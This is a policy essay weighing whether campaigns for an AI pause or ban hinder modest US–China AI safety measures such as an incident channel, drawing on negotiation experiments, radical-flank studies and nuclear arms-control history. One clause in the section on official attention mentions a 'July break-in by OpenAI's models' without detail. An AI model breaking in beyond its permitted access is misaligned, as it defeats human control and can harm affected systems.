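This condenses McGuire's argument a good deal. In the passage his critics quote from *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire is explaining why Beijing would probably refuse constraints on China. He thinks Beijing might come to want the "modest constraints" on American AI if it fell much further behind. He told Trump not to seek an agreement at the May summit, only to "create the conditions" for one later. To do so, he would combine a dialogue confined to safety with export controls tight enough to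 stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire and his critics therefore want nearly the same thing from the next round of talks, a narrow agenda that excludes chips. They disagree about what should happen outside the talks and what the talks should lead to.

The second target, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, is a better fit. He hoped for a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Less than eleven weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel is much less than a set of red lines, but it is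 the beginning of a crisis mechanism. Advice against unrealistic proposals depends on an estimate of what is realistic, and in 2026 such estimates could become outdated within months.

### Few officials and little time

Even an exchange needs people to conduct it, and few are well suited to the job. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the people in China best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. One example is the Cyberspace Administration, which runs China's mandatory tests of AI models. Xi's chief of staff chairs its parent commission, but the agency focuses mostly on domestic matters and, as far as Sheehan knows, has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

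Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, which made Vice-Premier He Lifeng his natural counterpart. Both men also handle the two countries' economic disputes. American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks on AI alone before Xi's visit on 24 September, mainly to set up a working group of technically qualified officials with authority to negotiate. Instead, AI had to be "squeezed into" a meeting about trade and other issues, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

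If a US–China meeting leaves an hour for AI, spending forty minutes on whether to cap training runs leaves twenty to decide who will staff an incident channel. The shortage of specialists may matter more than the shortage of time. A verified pause would need people who understand chips, models and inspection, and a government would want some of the same people to write the rules for the incident channel.

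Kimmel therefore wants the governments to start with whatever is most tractable, since the choices made for a first dialogue "will have an outsized impact". Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six experts from Track 2 or AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 on how much they mattered and how likely official talks were to make progress on them. The two groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable. But the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 and AI safety experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and drawn from one person's contacts and referrals, and experience of failed talks can make people too pessimistic as well as wiser. Still, the gap suggests why a proposal can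 seem reasonable to AI safety experts and fanciful to a diplomat. Kimmel's example is "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

Past talks between the two countries also give some support to narrow agendas. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some use in it. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea.

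Official attention is not quite the fixed sum that this argument assumes. In mid-September 2026, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Bold public proposals contributed to that concern, as did the July break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize for a deal that would fit on one page. His suggestion required nothing of the negotiators, and it may have interested a president who wants the prize.

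AI reached the top of the agenda and still had to be squeezed into a trade meeting, probably because alarm can change a leader's priorities within days, while training officials and freeing up their schedules takes much longer. If so, alarm should help most with measures that need little more than a leader's approval, such as a joint statement or an instruction to set up a channel. It should help less with a shared glossary, which takes experts months of work.

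The distinction between public and tabled asks also matters here, because only a tabled ask takes up negotiating time. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Washington did not propose a pause, so a pause cannot have used up the meeting. Public campaigns do take up some of officials' time, in briefings and rebuttals, but that time is unlikely to have come out of the few hours available with the Chinese.

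### Small steps held hostage to large ones

Negotiators sometimes insist that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so that the other side can't take the easy parts and leave. Under that rule, a hotline packaged with limits on training would have to wait until the limits were agreed, perhaps for years. MacCarthy and Schonander's separate tracks would prevent this. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly wants cooperation to have a "bounded scope" of high-risk problems, including incident reporting and crisis communication, according to aisafetychina's summary. Her aim is to keep security from becoming a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

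A government can make a hotline conditional on a larger agreement, and so can a legislature that tells its government what to negotiate. Campaigners cannot, because they do not take part in the negotiations. The Center for American Progress wanted a hotline and talks about pacing on the same agenda, but it made neither conditional on the other. Only its proposed definition of a "genuine security threat" ties a small step directly to a large one.

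A public proposal could still do harm by frightening people at home who would otherwise accept a small step. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, likes crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But in *AI Dialogue with China*, it worries that "productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints", which would hold back whichever country honoured them. It advises holding talks without signing any agreement.

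Somebody with that fear would find the drift set out as a plan in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, where a joint declaration and secure channels are the first two stages on the way to a ban on large training runs. Opponents of a treaty could therefore try to block the hotline for the same reason that supporters want it, even if no official ever proposes the treaty. This is a plausible drawback of publishing such plans, and people who argue for stages rarely account for it. However, R Street's position suggests that the harm has been small so far. Its warning draws on the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention and doesn't mention any pause campaign, and the think tank did not oppose a crisis channel because of it.

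### Discrediting moderate allies

Radicals can raise or lower support for moderates on the same side. Social scientists call this the *radical flank effect*. People who lobby on AI safety in Washington have argued for years about whether the effect is negative in their case, and those who think it is often speak of "poisoning the well".

Critics of bold proposals argue that an extreme demand may slightly narrow the range of policies considered acceptable, by making the person who asks, and everyone who sounds similar, look unreasonable. They think the image of an Overton window misleads because it suggests that pushing always widens that range. Busy officials can't study every proposal, so they rely on signs of credibility and consensus. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents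 of regulation could then bring up "bombing data centres" against people who wanted companies to file reports.

The critics prefer to build on small wins, which they argue are hard to reverse and make the next request smaller. Their example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose reporting rules gave a government office the job of collecting information about frontier models. A later government could expand that office rather than create one. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so small wins can also be easy to reverse.

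One reply is that moderation gives advocates little protection, because opponents of regulation call even mild rules extreme. California's SB 1047 is an imperfect example, because it went well beyond reporting. Developers of very expensive models would have needed safety protocols, a way to shut a model down and yearly outside audits, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These requirements fell far short of a pause, but opponents still campaigned against the bill as a threat to the industry. If advocates will be called extreme anyway, they lose less by proposing something extreme. This argument has some force, but it could be used to defend almost any demand, however foolish, and an accusation of extremism does more damage when the accuser can support it with a real quotation.

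Another reply comes from an advocate who asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They disliked visitors who were badly informed or did not understand which committee had to approve what, and none complained that ideas were too radical. This is useful evidence, though the policymakers may have been polite to an advocate, and those who refuse to meet radicals would have had no such meetings to complain about. People with radical proposals also have more chances to look badly informed, because creating an agency to license training runs is harder to explain than amending a reporting rule.

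Pause campaigns could hurt the prospects of a US–China hotline only if the campaigners' poor reputation spread to the people proposing the hotline. Those proposers include former diplomats, Carnegie scholars, a free-market think tank and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and few officials would confuse any of them with PauseAI. Bessent publicly dismissed a pause on 8 September and proposed the alert system twelve days later. If the pause campaigns had discredited all AI safety diplomacy, he would have had good reason to avoid it. Groups that ask for bold and modest measures at once, as the Center for American Progress does, run a greater risk.

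Public statements by outsiders might also make Beijing less receptive to talks. Triolo criticised an Anthropic policy memo calling for tighter export controls on these grounds. Describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes, he wrote, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. If he is right, an outsider can damage talks without proposing any agreement. But he objects to hostility towards China, and a proposal can be very bold without being hostile.

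### Objections to the treaty itself

Several writers who appear to support the crowding-out argument actually object to a binding AI agreement itself. They think it would be bad or worthless even if proposing it did not get in the way of modest agreements.

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg take this furthest in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it is behind, intends to cheat and knows that American courts will make American companies comply. They think verification is close to impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. McGuire starts from nearly the opposite premise. He thinks Beijing deeply distrusts arms control, which its strategists regard as a way for great powers to protect their advantages,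 and would be very unlikely to accept real limits. Both views imply that a treaty signed today would fail, but Dodge and Hochberg's view implies that Beijing would respond eagerly to a bold American proposal, while McGuire's implies a cold response.

| Authors | Main objection to a binding deal now | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | The two sides lack the trust to negotiate | Regular exchange on testing and safeguards |
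| Sheehan | Agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach | Safety in parallel, with binding agreements as a bonus |
| Singer | A grand bargain is unrealistic and undesirable | Narrow talks on testing for extreme risks |
| Xiao | Sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic | Exercises, terminology, incident communication |
| McGuire | Nobody could verify it, and China would not comply | Narrow dialogue with much tighter export controls |
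| R Street Institute | Limits favour whoever cheats | Crisis channels and voluntary norms |
| Dodge and Hochberg | China would cheat while America obeyed | Deny China the technology and go faster |

Most of these objections have little bearing on whether asking for a treaty delays a hotline. Somebody who expects China to cheat should oppose the treaty whether or not asking for it does any harm, while somebody who thinks bold proposals crowd out modest agreements might welcome the treaty in ten years and object only to raising it now. Dodge and Hochberg have no modest agreement that they want to protect, so their objections don't support the crowding-out argument. Sheehan does make that argument, though only in passing, and he concedes that his own approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would need to adapt quickly. Bolder proposals would be useful then, because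 governments can adapt faster if somebody has already worked out what a stronger agreement would contain.

### Other reasons why talks fail

The people who know these dialogues best mostly blame their collapse on things other than bold proposals. Kimmel lists House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, after which China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Earlier, the NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet each caused a major withdrawal from contact. The 2024 talks on AI in Geneva went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. In September 2026 Xiao blamed sanctions and technology restrictions imposed just before a meeting, and the habit of describing every development in AI as a contest. She also faulted Beijing for not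 publishing a clear agenda of its own, which left Americans to shape much of the discussion.

Campaigns for a pause or a ban appear in none of these accounts of failure, though they could still have added to a delay that had larger causes. The agreement on an incident channel came days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, but that shows only that the campaigns did not prevent it. Better evidence that bold proposals get in the way would be a Chinese official who refused to name emergency contacts until the Americans dropped the subject of pacing, or an American official who shelved a hotline for fear of being associated with people who want a ban.

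## What experiments show about large first requests and radical campaigners

Researchers can't rerun the US–China talks with and without a pause proposal, but psychologists can run a similar comparison by making a large demand of some randomly chosen volunteers and not of others. They have tested high opening offers in bargaining, large favours asked before small ones, and radical groups that campaign alongside moderate ones. In each case they found an effect that might help a modest measure, but some of the details weaken the case for bold proposals.

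### High opening offers

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments on bargaining between buyers and sellers. Whoever made the first offer got the better result, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on information inconsistent with the offer, which was the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, the worst price the opponent would accept in another, and the recipient's own target in the third.

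Later studies mostly agree that high first offers benefit the negotiators who make them but also have drawbacks. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened ambitiously did better than those who opened moderately by 1.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around the average), which is very large for psychology. But ambitious offers also led to fewer deals (a difference of 0.42 standard deviations) and left recipients less satisfied (0.40). The estimate for lost deals is the least certain because it rests on 13 results, compared with 187 for the benefit of ambition.

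The benefit and the damage seem to have different causes. In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues found that a high offer raised counteroffers by making people think of reasons to justify it. For example, a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 notices the spacious backyard and the oak floors. Anger caused the lost deals and the dissatisfaction. So a negotiator might keep some of the benefit by being ambitious without giving offence. The question about pacing that the Center for American Progress suggested should provoke less anger than a demand, though it would probably also have less effect on the counteroffer.

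In *Starting high and ending with nothing*, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended recipients and led them to walk away. Research that leaves out such failures makes high offers look more effective than they are, and according to Petrowsky and colleagues, researchers have often left them out. Suppose ten sellers ask for double the going price. Six sell at a 30 percent premium and four sell nothing. A study that counted only the six sales would report a 30 percent gain, but the ten sellers together earned 22 percent less than if all of them had sold at the going price.

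Real negotiations may also fail more often than laboratory ones. *Negotiation Impasses*, a review by Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), found that the tasks used in experiments bias volunteers towards agreement. Volunteers also have no voters or party colleagues to punish them for conceding.

These studies suggest that a high opening demand improves the terms of the deals that are reached but makes deals somewhat rarer, so they give no reason to think that it makes a hotline more likely. They are somewhat encouraging for a government that already expects a hotline and wants a better one, but a government that doubts it will get one at all should worry more about losing the deal.

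### A large request followed by a small one

A different technique, which psychologists call *door-in-the-face* because the asker expects the door to be slammed on the first request, does affect whether people say yes. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17 percent agreed. Other students first heard a much larger request, to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. They refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip.

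Cialdini and colleagues explained this by a rule of give and take. When the person asking moves to a smaller request, the other person feels obliged to concede something in return. In their second experiment, they tested this explanation by having one person make the large request and a different person make the small one. Only about one student in ten then agreed to the small request, compared with more than half when the same person made both requests and nearly a third when nobody made the large one. With around twenty students in each group, the drop from a third to a tenth could be chance, but the large first request clearly no longer increased agreement.

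The basic effect has replicated better than many from its era. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the original procedure and found compliance rates about as high as those 45 years earlier.

Research by Feeley and colleagues, reported by Medical Xpress (2012), found that door-in-the-face is good at getting people to agree but much less good at getting them to hand over money. A friend who has just refused to lend $500 will readily promise $20, but may then not hand it over. This is a serious limitation for an incident channel, because governments could agree to set one up and then leave calls unanswered, as happened with the American call about the balloon in 2023.

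### Radical tactics and radical aims

Campaigners who never meet a Chinese official might still help by making the hotline's supporters look reasonable by comparison at home. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this kind of effect in two online experiments, with 1,116 and 1,656 participants. Each person read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda independently, which earlier work had not done.

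In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, doused streets with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its radical tactics were damaging companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the second, moderate group was as follows:

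| The other group's tactics and agenda | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates, by about 4 points out of 100 in the climate experiment. Participants who read about stone-throwing saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. A radical agenda did not significantly change support in either experiment. It made people identify somewhat more with the moderate animal rights group, but this effect did not appear in the larger climate experiment.

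This finding weakens the case that a proposed ban on superintelligence would make a hotline look good by contrast. The campaigns for a pause or a ban mostly combine a radical agenda with conventional tactics, such as petitions, open letters and a bill in Congress. That puts them in the third row of the table, where support for the moderates is only slightly higher than in the first row. Their aims may also reduce their own support. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused. A campaign could therefore make itself unpopular without helping its moderate allies.

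Simpson and colleagues suspect that agendas matter less because the public learns more from what activists do than from what they write in mission statements. A bill that threatens developers with 20 years in prison is perhaps closer to an action, so this finding may not hold for AI. On the other hand, participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers concede makes contrast easier to find. People who hear about a ban in one month and a hotline in another may not compare them.

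Ostarek, Ozden and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its gantries. The researchers surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people just after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth.

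The protests coincided with COP27, the United Nations climate conference, so people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about climate change. The researchers reply that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. This makes the conference a less likely explanation, though it is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, describe the evidence for flank effects from surveys around real events as very small.

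Results from other experiments conflict on whether there is any effect. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, showed 8,001 people in France one of four protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or none. Extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. They reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 485 and 455 people, on campus catering in the United Kingdom and fracking in the United States. In one, moderates gained from the radicals' presence, while in the other the radicals simply lost support. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom. Disruptive activists became less popular but the wider climate cause did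 not suffer, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults may explain part of the disagreement. *They're going too far* found that a moderate group benefited from radicals mainly by distancing itself from them. Its average support was 4.60 when it distanced itself from radicals, compared with 3.72 when it distanced itself from fellow moderates. Endorsing radicals made little difference, with average support of 3.96, compared with 3.84 for endorsing fellow moderates.

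If this carries over to AI, a hotline proposal would benefit most when its proponents openly reject a ban. Treasury Secretary Bessent did something like this in September 2026, when he dismissed a pause and then proposed an alert system, although he is hardly part of the campaigners' movement. The Center for American Progress, which asked for both a red phone and talks on pacing, would benefit little. The division of labour that PauseAI favours would work best if its moderate partners denounced PauseAI, which could strain their partnership.

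Any gain may also be brief. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It compared coverage of Last Generation, known for blocking roads, with coverage of the more moderate Fridays for Future. After 30 days of heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted. Comments were also more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. The gains did not appear over longer periods. If AI followed the same pattern, moderates would gain a month of sympathy, mainly from people who were already sympathetic, which would be of limited use in diplomacy that takes several months.

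Even the favourable results may not extend to policies such as an incident channel. Simpson and colleagues and Social Change Lab both found more support for a moderate organisation, but neither reported more support for moderate policies. Most of the public has probably never heard of an incident channel, and people might come to like the think tanks that recommend one without caring any more about whether it exists.

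Researchers could test the AI case directly and cheaply by showing a random half of their participants a news report about the Sanders–Casar bill, then asking all of them whether they support a US–China incident channel. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is a useful starting point because it measures support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning advanced AI. But it is an opinion survey that does not vary what people read, so it cannot show whether hearing about a ban changes their view of a milder proposal.

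Such an experiment might find little contrast because many people don't consider a pause extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which about 60 percent of respondents supported the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

### When a bold demand is worth the risk

Whether a government should make a bold demand depends on how much it could gain and how likely the talks are to collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident channel has a 40 percent chance of agreement if Washington asks for nothing more. If Washington first asks for a verified pause, the chance rises to 60 percent if the talks survive and falls to zero if they collapse. With a risk of collapse *c*, the bold request leaves a chance of 0.6 × (1 − *c*), which is more than 0.4 only if *c* is below one third.

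More generally, if the chance of an agreement is *p* without the bold demand and *q* with it when talks survive, and the demand has a chance *c* of ending the talks, then the demand helps only if *c* is below 1 − *p*/*q*.

| Chance without the bold demand | Chance with it, if talks survive | Break-even risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 45% | 11% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% |
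| 70% | 90% | 22% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two chances. A gain of 20 points justifies a 67 percent risk of collapse when the channel was unlikely, but only a 22 percent risk when it was probable. So a bold demand makes most sense early or when talks are stalled, and least sense just before the two sides sign.

If discussion of a pause collapses, there may still be some chance of a channel later. If that chance were 20 percent, the break-even risk of collapse in the main example would rise from 33 to 50 percent. If it stayed at the original 40 percent because different officials were negotiating the channel separately, the bold demand could not reduce the chance of a channel. Separate tracks, which MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for other reasons, would therefore make bold demands safer.

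The calculation also leaves out the value of the pause itself. Suppose Beijing had a 2 percent chance of accepting a pause if talks survived, and a pause were worth 20 channels. This would add as much expected value as a further 40 percent chance of a channel, and the break-even risk would rise to 60 percent. People who agree entirely about how negotiations work may therefore still disagree about proposing a pause, simply because they value it differently.

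The bargaining studies give a rough idea of the risk. Under a standard conversion, the effect on lost deals that Petrowsky and colleagues found means that the odds of failure are about 2.1 times as high after an ambitious opening. If 10 percent of negotiations would have failed anyway, about 19 percent would fail after an ambitious opening. If 30 percent would have failed, about 48 percent would. In the first case, the ambitious opening destroys about a tenth of the deals that would otherwise have survived, and in the second, about a quarter. Both shares are below one third, so in the main example the ambitious opening would be worth the risk.

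The weak point is the assumed rise from 40 to 60 percent. The bargaining studies cannot support it because they show better prices, not a higher chance of agreement. Door-in-the-face can produce a rise that large or larger, but only when the same person makes both the large request and the small one that follows. For a public campaign that no government takes up, both the gain and the risk are probably much smaller. If such a campaign raised the chance of a channel from 40 to 41 percent, it would help only if its risk of wrecking the talks was below about 2.4 percent.

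### From volunteers to governments

The largest obstacle to applying these results is probably that campaigners and governments are separate parties. When PauseAI asks for a pause and the US Treasury asks for a hotline, the requests come from different parties, and Cialdini and colleagues found that a large first request didn't help under that condition. The US government has made no concession for China to reciprocate. An American official could make one by proposing a pause and then withdrawing it, but Chinese officials would have to believe that the United States had wanted the pause. Bessent's public statement that the United States can't pause would make that hard to believe.

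Anchoring raises a different difficulty because it concerns numbers. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, describes an effect in which people's numerical judgments depend on numbers they have already seen. This could well matter for a hotline's reply deadline. But a pause and a hotline are different policies, with different costs and different ministries in charge, so a demand for a pause gives negotiators no number to adjust downwards when they discuss a hotline. Anchoring is more plausible when the bold and modest demands are on the same scale, such as the size of training runs that each side must report.

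The effect of a large first request would probably still be weaker in US–China talks than in the laboratory. Petrowsky and colleagues found that both the benefits and the harms of first offers shrink as the number and variety of issues grow, and US–China talks cover trade and much else besides AI. A delegation that arrives with instructions also has its own target in mind already. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, having such a target was one of the things that cancelled the advantage of the first offer. According to Columbia Business School, Galinsky advises people to go first only when they know what the thing on offer is worth to the market, the other side and themselves. An incident channel has no market price, and American officials can only guess what one is worth to Beijing.

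Volunteers in a bargaining experiment usually never meet again, but the US and Chinese governments will keep dealing with each other for decades. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) argues that anchoring can bring short-term gains and long-term losses, because the other side thinks worse of whoever uses it and others may hear of it. It cites an earlier finding that experienced negotiators made larger profits, except when they had a reputation for hard bargaining. The dissatisfaction that ambitious offers cause is therefore more worrying in diplomacy, where a resentful government can refuse later talks, than in a house sale, where the buyer keeps the house even if resentful.

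The flank experiments measure what members of the public in Western democracies think of activist groups, which is even further removed from a decision in Beijing. The typical gain is a few points out of a hundred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* says that even at home, greater concern "may shift the discourse" without a corresponding shift in policy. Campaigns can sometimes also influence politicians by drawing attention to an issue. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to address them, although the press mostly wrote about the disruption. An AI campaign could similarly push incident reporting up the agenda in Washington, without making any other group look moderate by comparison. Chinese officials do not answer to American voters, so such a campaign matters to them mainly because of what Washington then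 proposes and what they think the campaign reveals about American intentions.

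## What happened when arms control talks began with sweeping demands

Several times since 1945, governments or campaigners have begun arms control efforts with a demand about as sweeping as an AI pause. The results range from complete failure to a treaty that went further than the original demand. In four of these episodes, a smaller agreement was also under discussion, so we can examine how the larger demand affected it.

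### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building them. It proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every nuclear plant with a military use. The United States would hand over its bombs in phases once the authority existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that even the new UN Charter did not place such binding or intrusive obligations on its members.

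President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 with changes that made it harder for Moscow to accept. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto would protect them. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little until later, so Washington could learn what it wanted to know and then stop. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, secrecy about its atomic research and about its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

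The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only then discuss controls. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Gromyko later said that Moscow could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the haggling went on until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The much weaker International Atomic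 Energy Agency followed in 1957.

In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, suggested a smaller first step, a UN agency to share scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Inspections would come next, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to set up the UN commission. Six months later the two governments were arguing about who would disarm first, and scientific exchange had largely disappeared from the talks.

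Exchange was already in trouble for other reasons, even though this looks like crowding out. News of a Soviet spy ring became public in early 1946. Many Americans also believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let Moscow build a bomb if it leaked, and scientists repeatedly explained, with little effect, that no such secret existed. Truman would have struggled to share nuclear physics with the Soviet Union even if nobody had proposed a world uranium authority.

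Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow like a threat to its survival. By mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda. Documents from Stalin's personal files, which the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces, support this for the Soviet side. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

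Baruch's call to abolish the veto is the clearest example of a bold demand doing damage. He made it the centrepiece of his public case. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann and Acheson himself pointed out that abolition hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, which no veto could prevent. Baruch could have traded the demand away and lost almost nothing, but he had told the public and Congress that it was essential, which left him little room to compromise. Campaigning publicly for an opening position makes it harder for a negotiator to make concessions later.

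But the plan also broadened what people could discuss. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and counts broadening the discussion among the real uses of the comparison. Some of the works revive the 1946 idea of international control. So the Acheson–Lilienthal report has made scholars bolder nearly eighty years later, though it did nothing for scientific exchange at the time.

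### The test ban and the hotline, 1958 to 1963

By the mid-1950s hydrogen bomb tests were scattering radioactive fallout across the world. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and an international campaign to end all nuclear testing grew. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a comprehensive ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three soon stopped testing while they negotiated. In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a far larger step at the UN, *general and complete disarmament*, under which every country would give up its armed forces within four years. President John F. Kennedy presented an American plan with the same name two years later, and both governments used their plans mainly to compete for world opinion.

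The comprehensive test ban was a more serious proposal, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections it needed. Instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly well from a distance, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground blast from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union every year, and Moscow suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The Americans first asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviets offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961 and restored it in December 1962.

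Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick sites at random, seven inspections have a 55 percent chance of finding at least one test, and three have a 28 percent chance. Good seismologists would do better than random. Seven inspections were therefore much more likely to catch a test, but even three would have made a series of secret tests risky. The US Senate probably constrained Kennedy more than the risk of missing tests did, because a treaty needs two thirds of the votes there and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few.

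A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough, while Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. The United States had come down from 20 inspections to seven and the Soviet Union had gone up from zero to three, but neither moved further.

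The smaller measure was a partial ban, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. It needed no inspectors on anyone's territory. The aim of a comprehensive ban did not delay it much on the American side. President Dwight Eisenhower suggested an atmospheric ban in April 1959, six months into the talks. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961, and in August 1962 their governments proposed a partial treaty and a comprehensive one at the same time.

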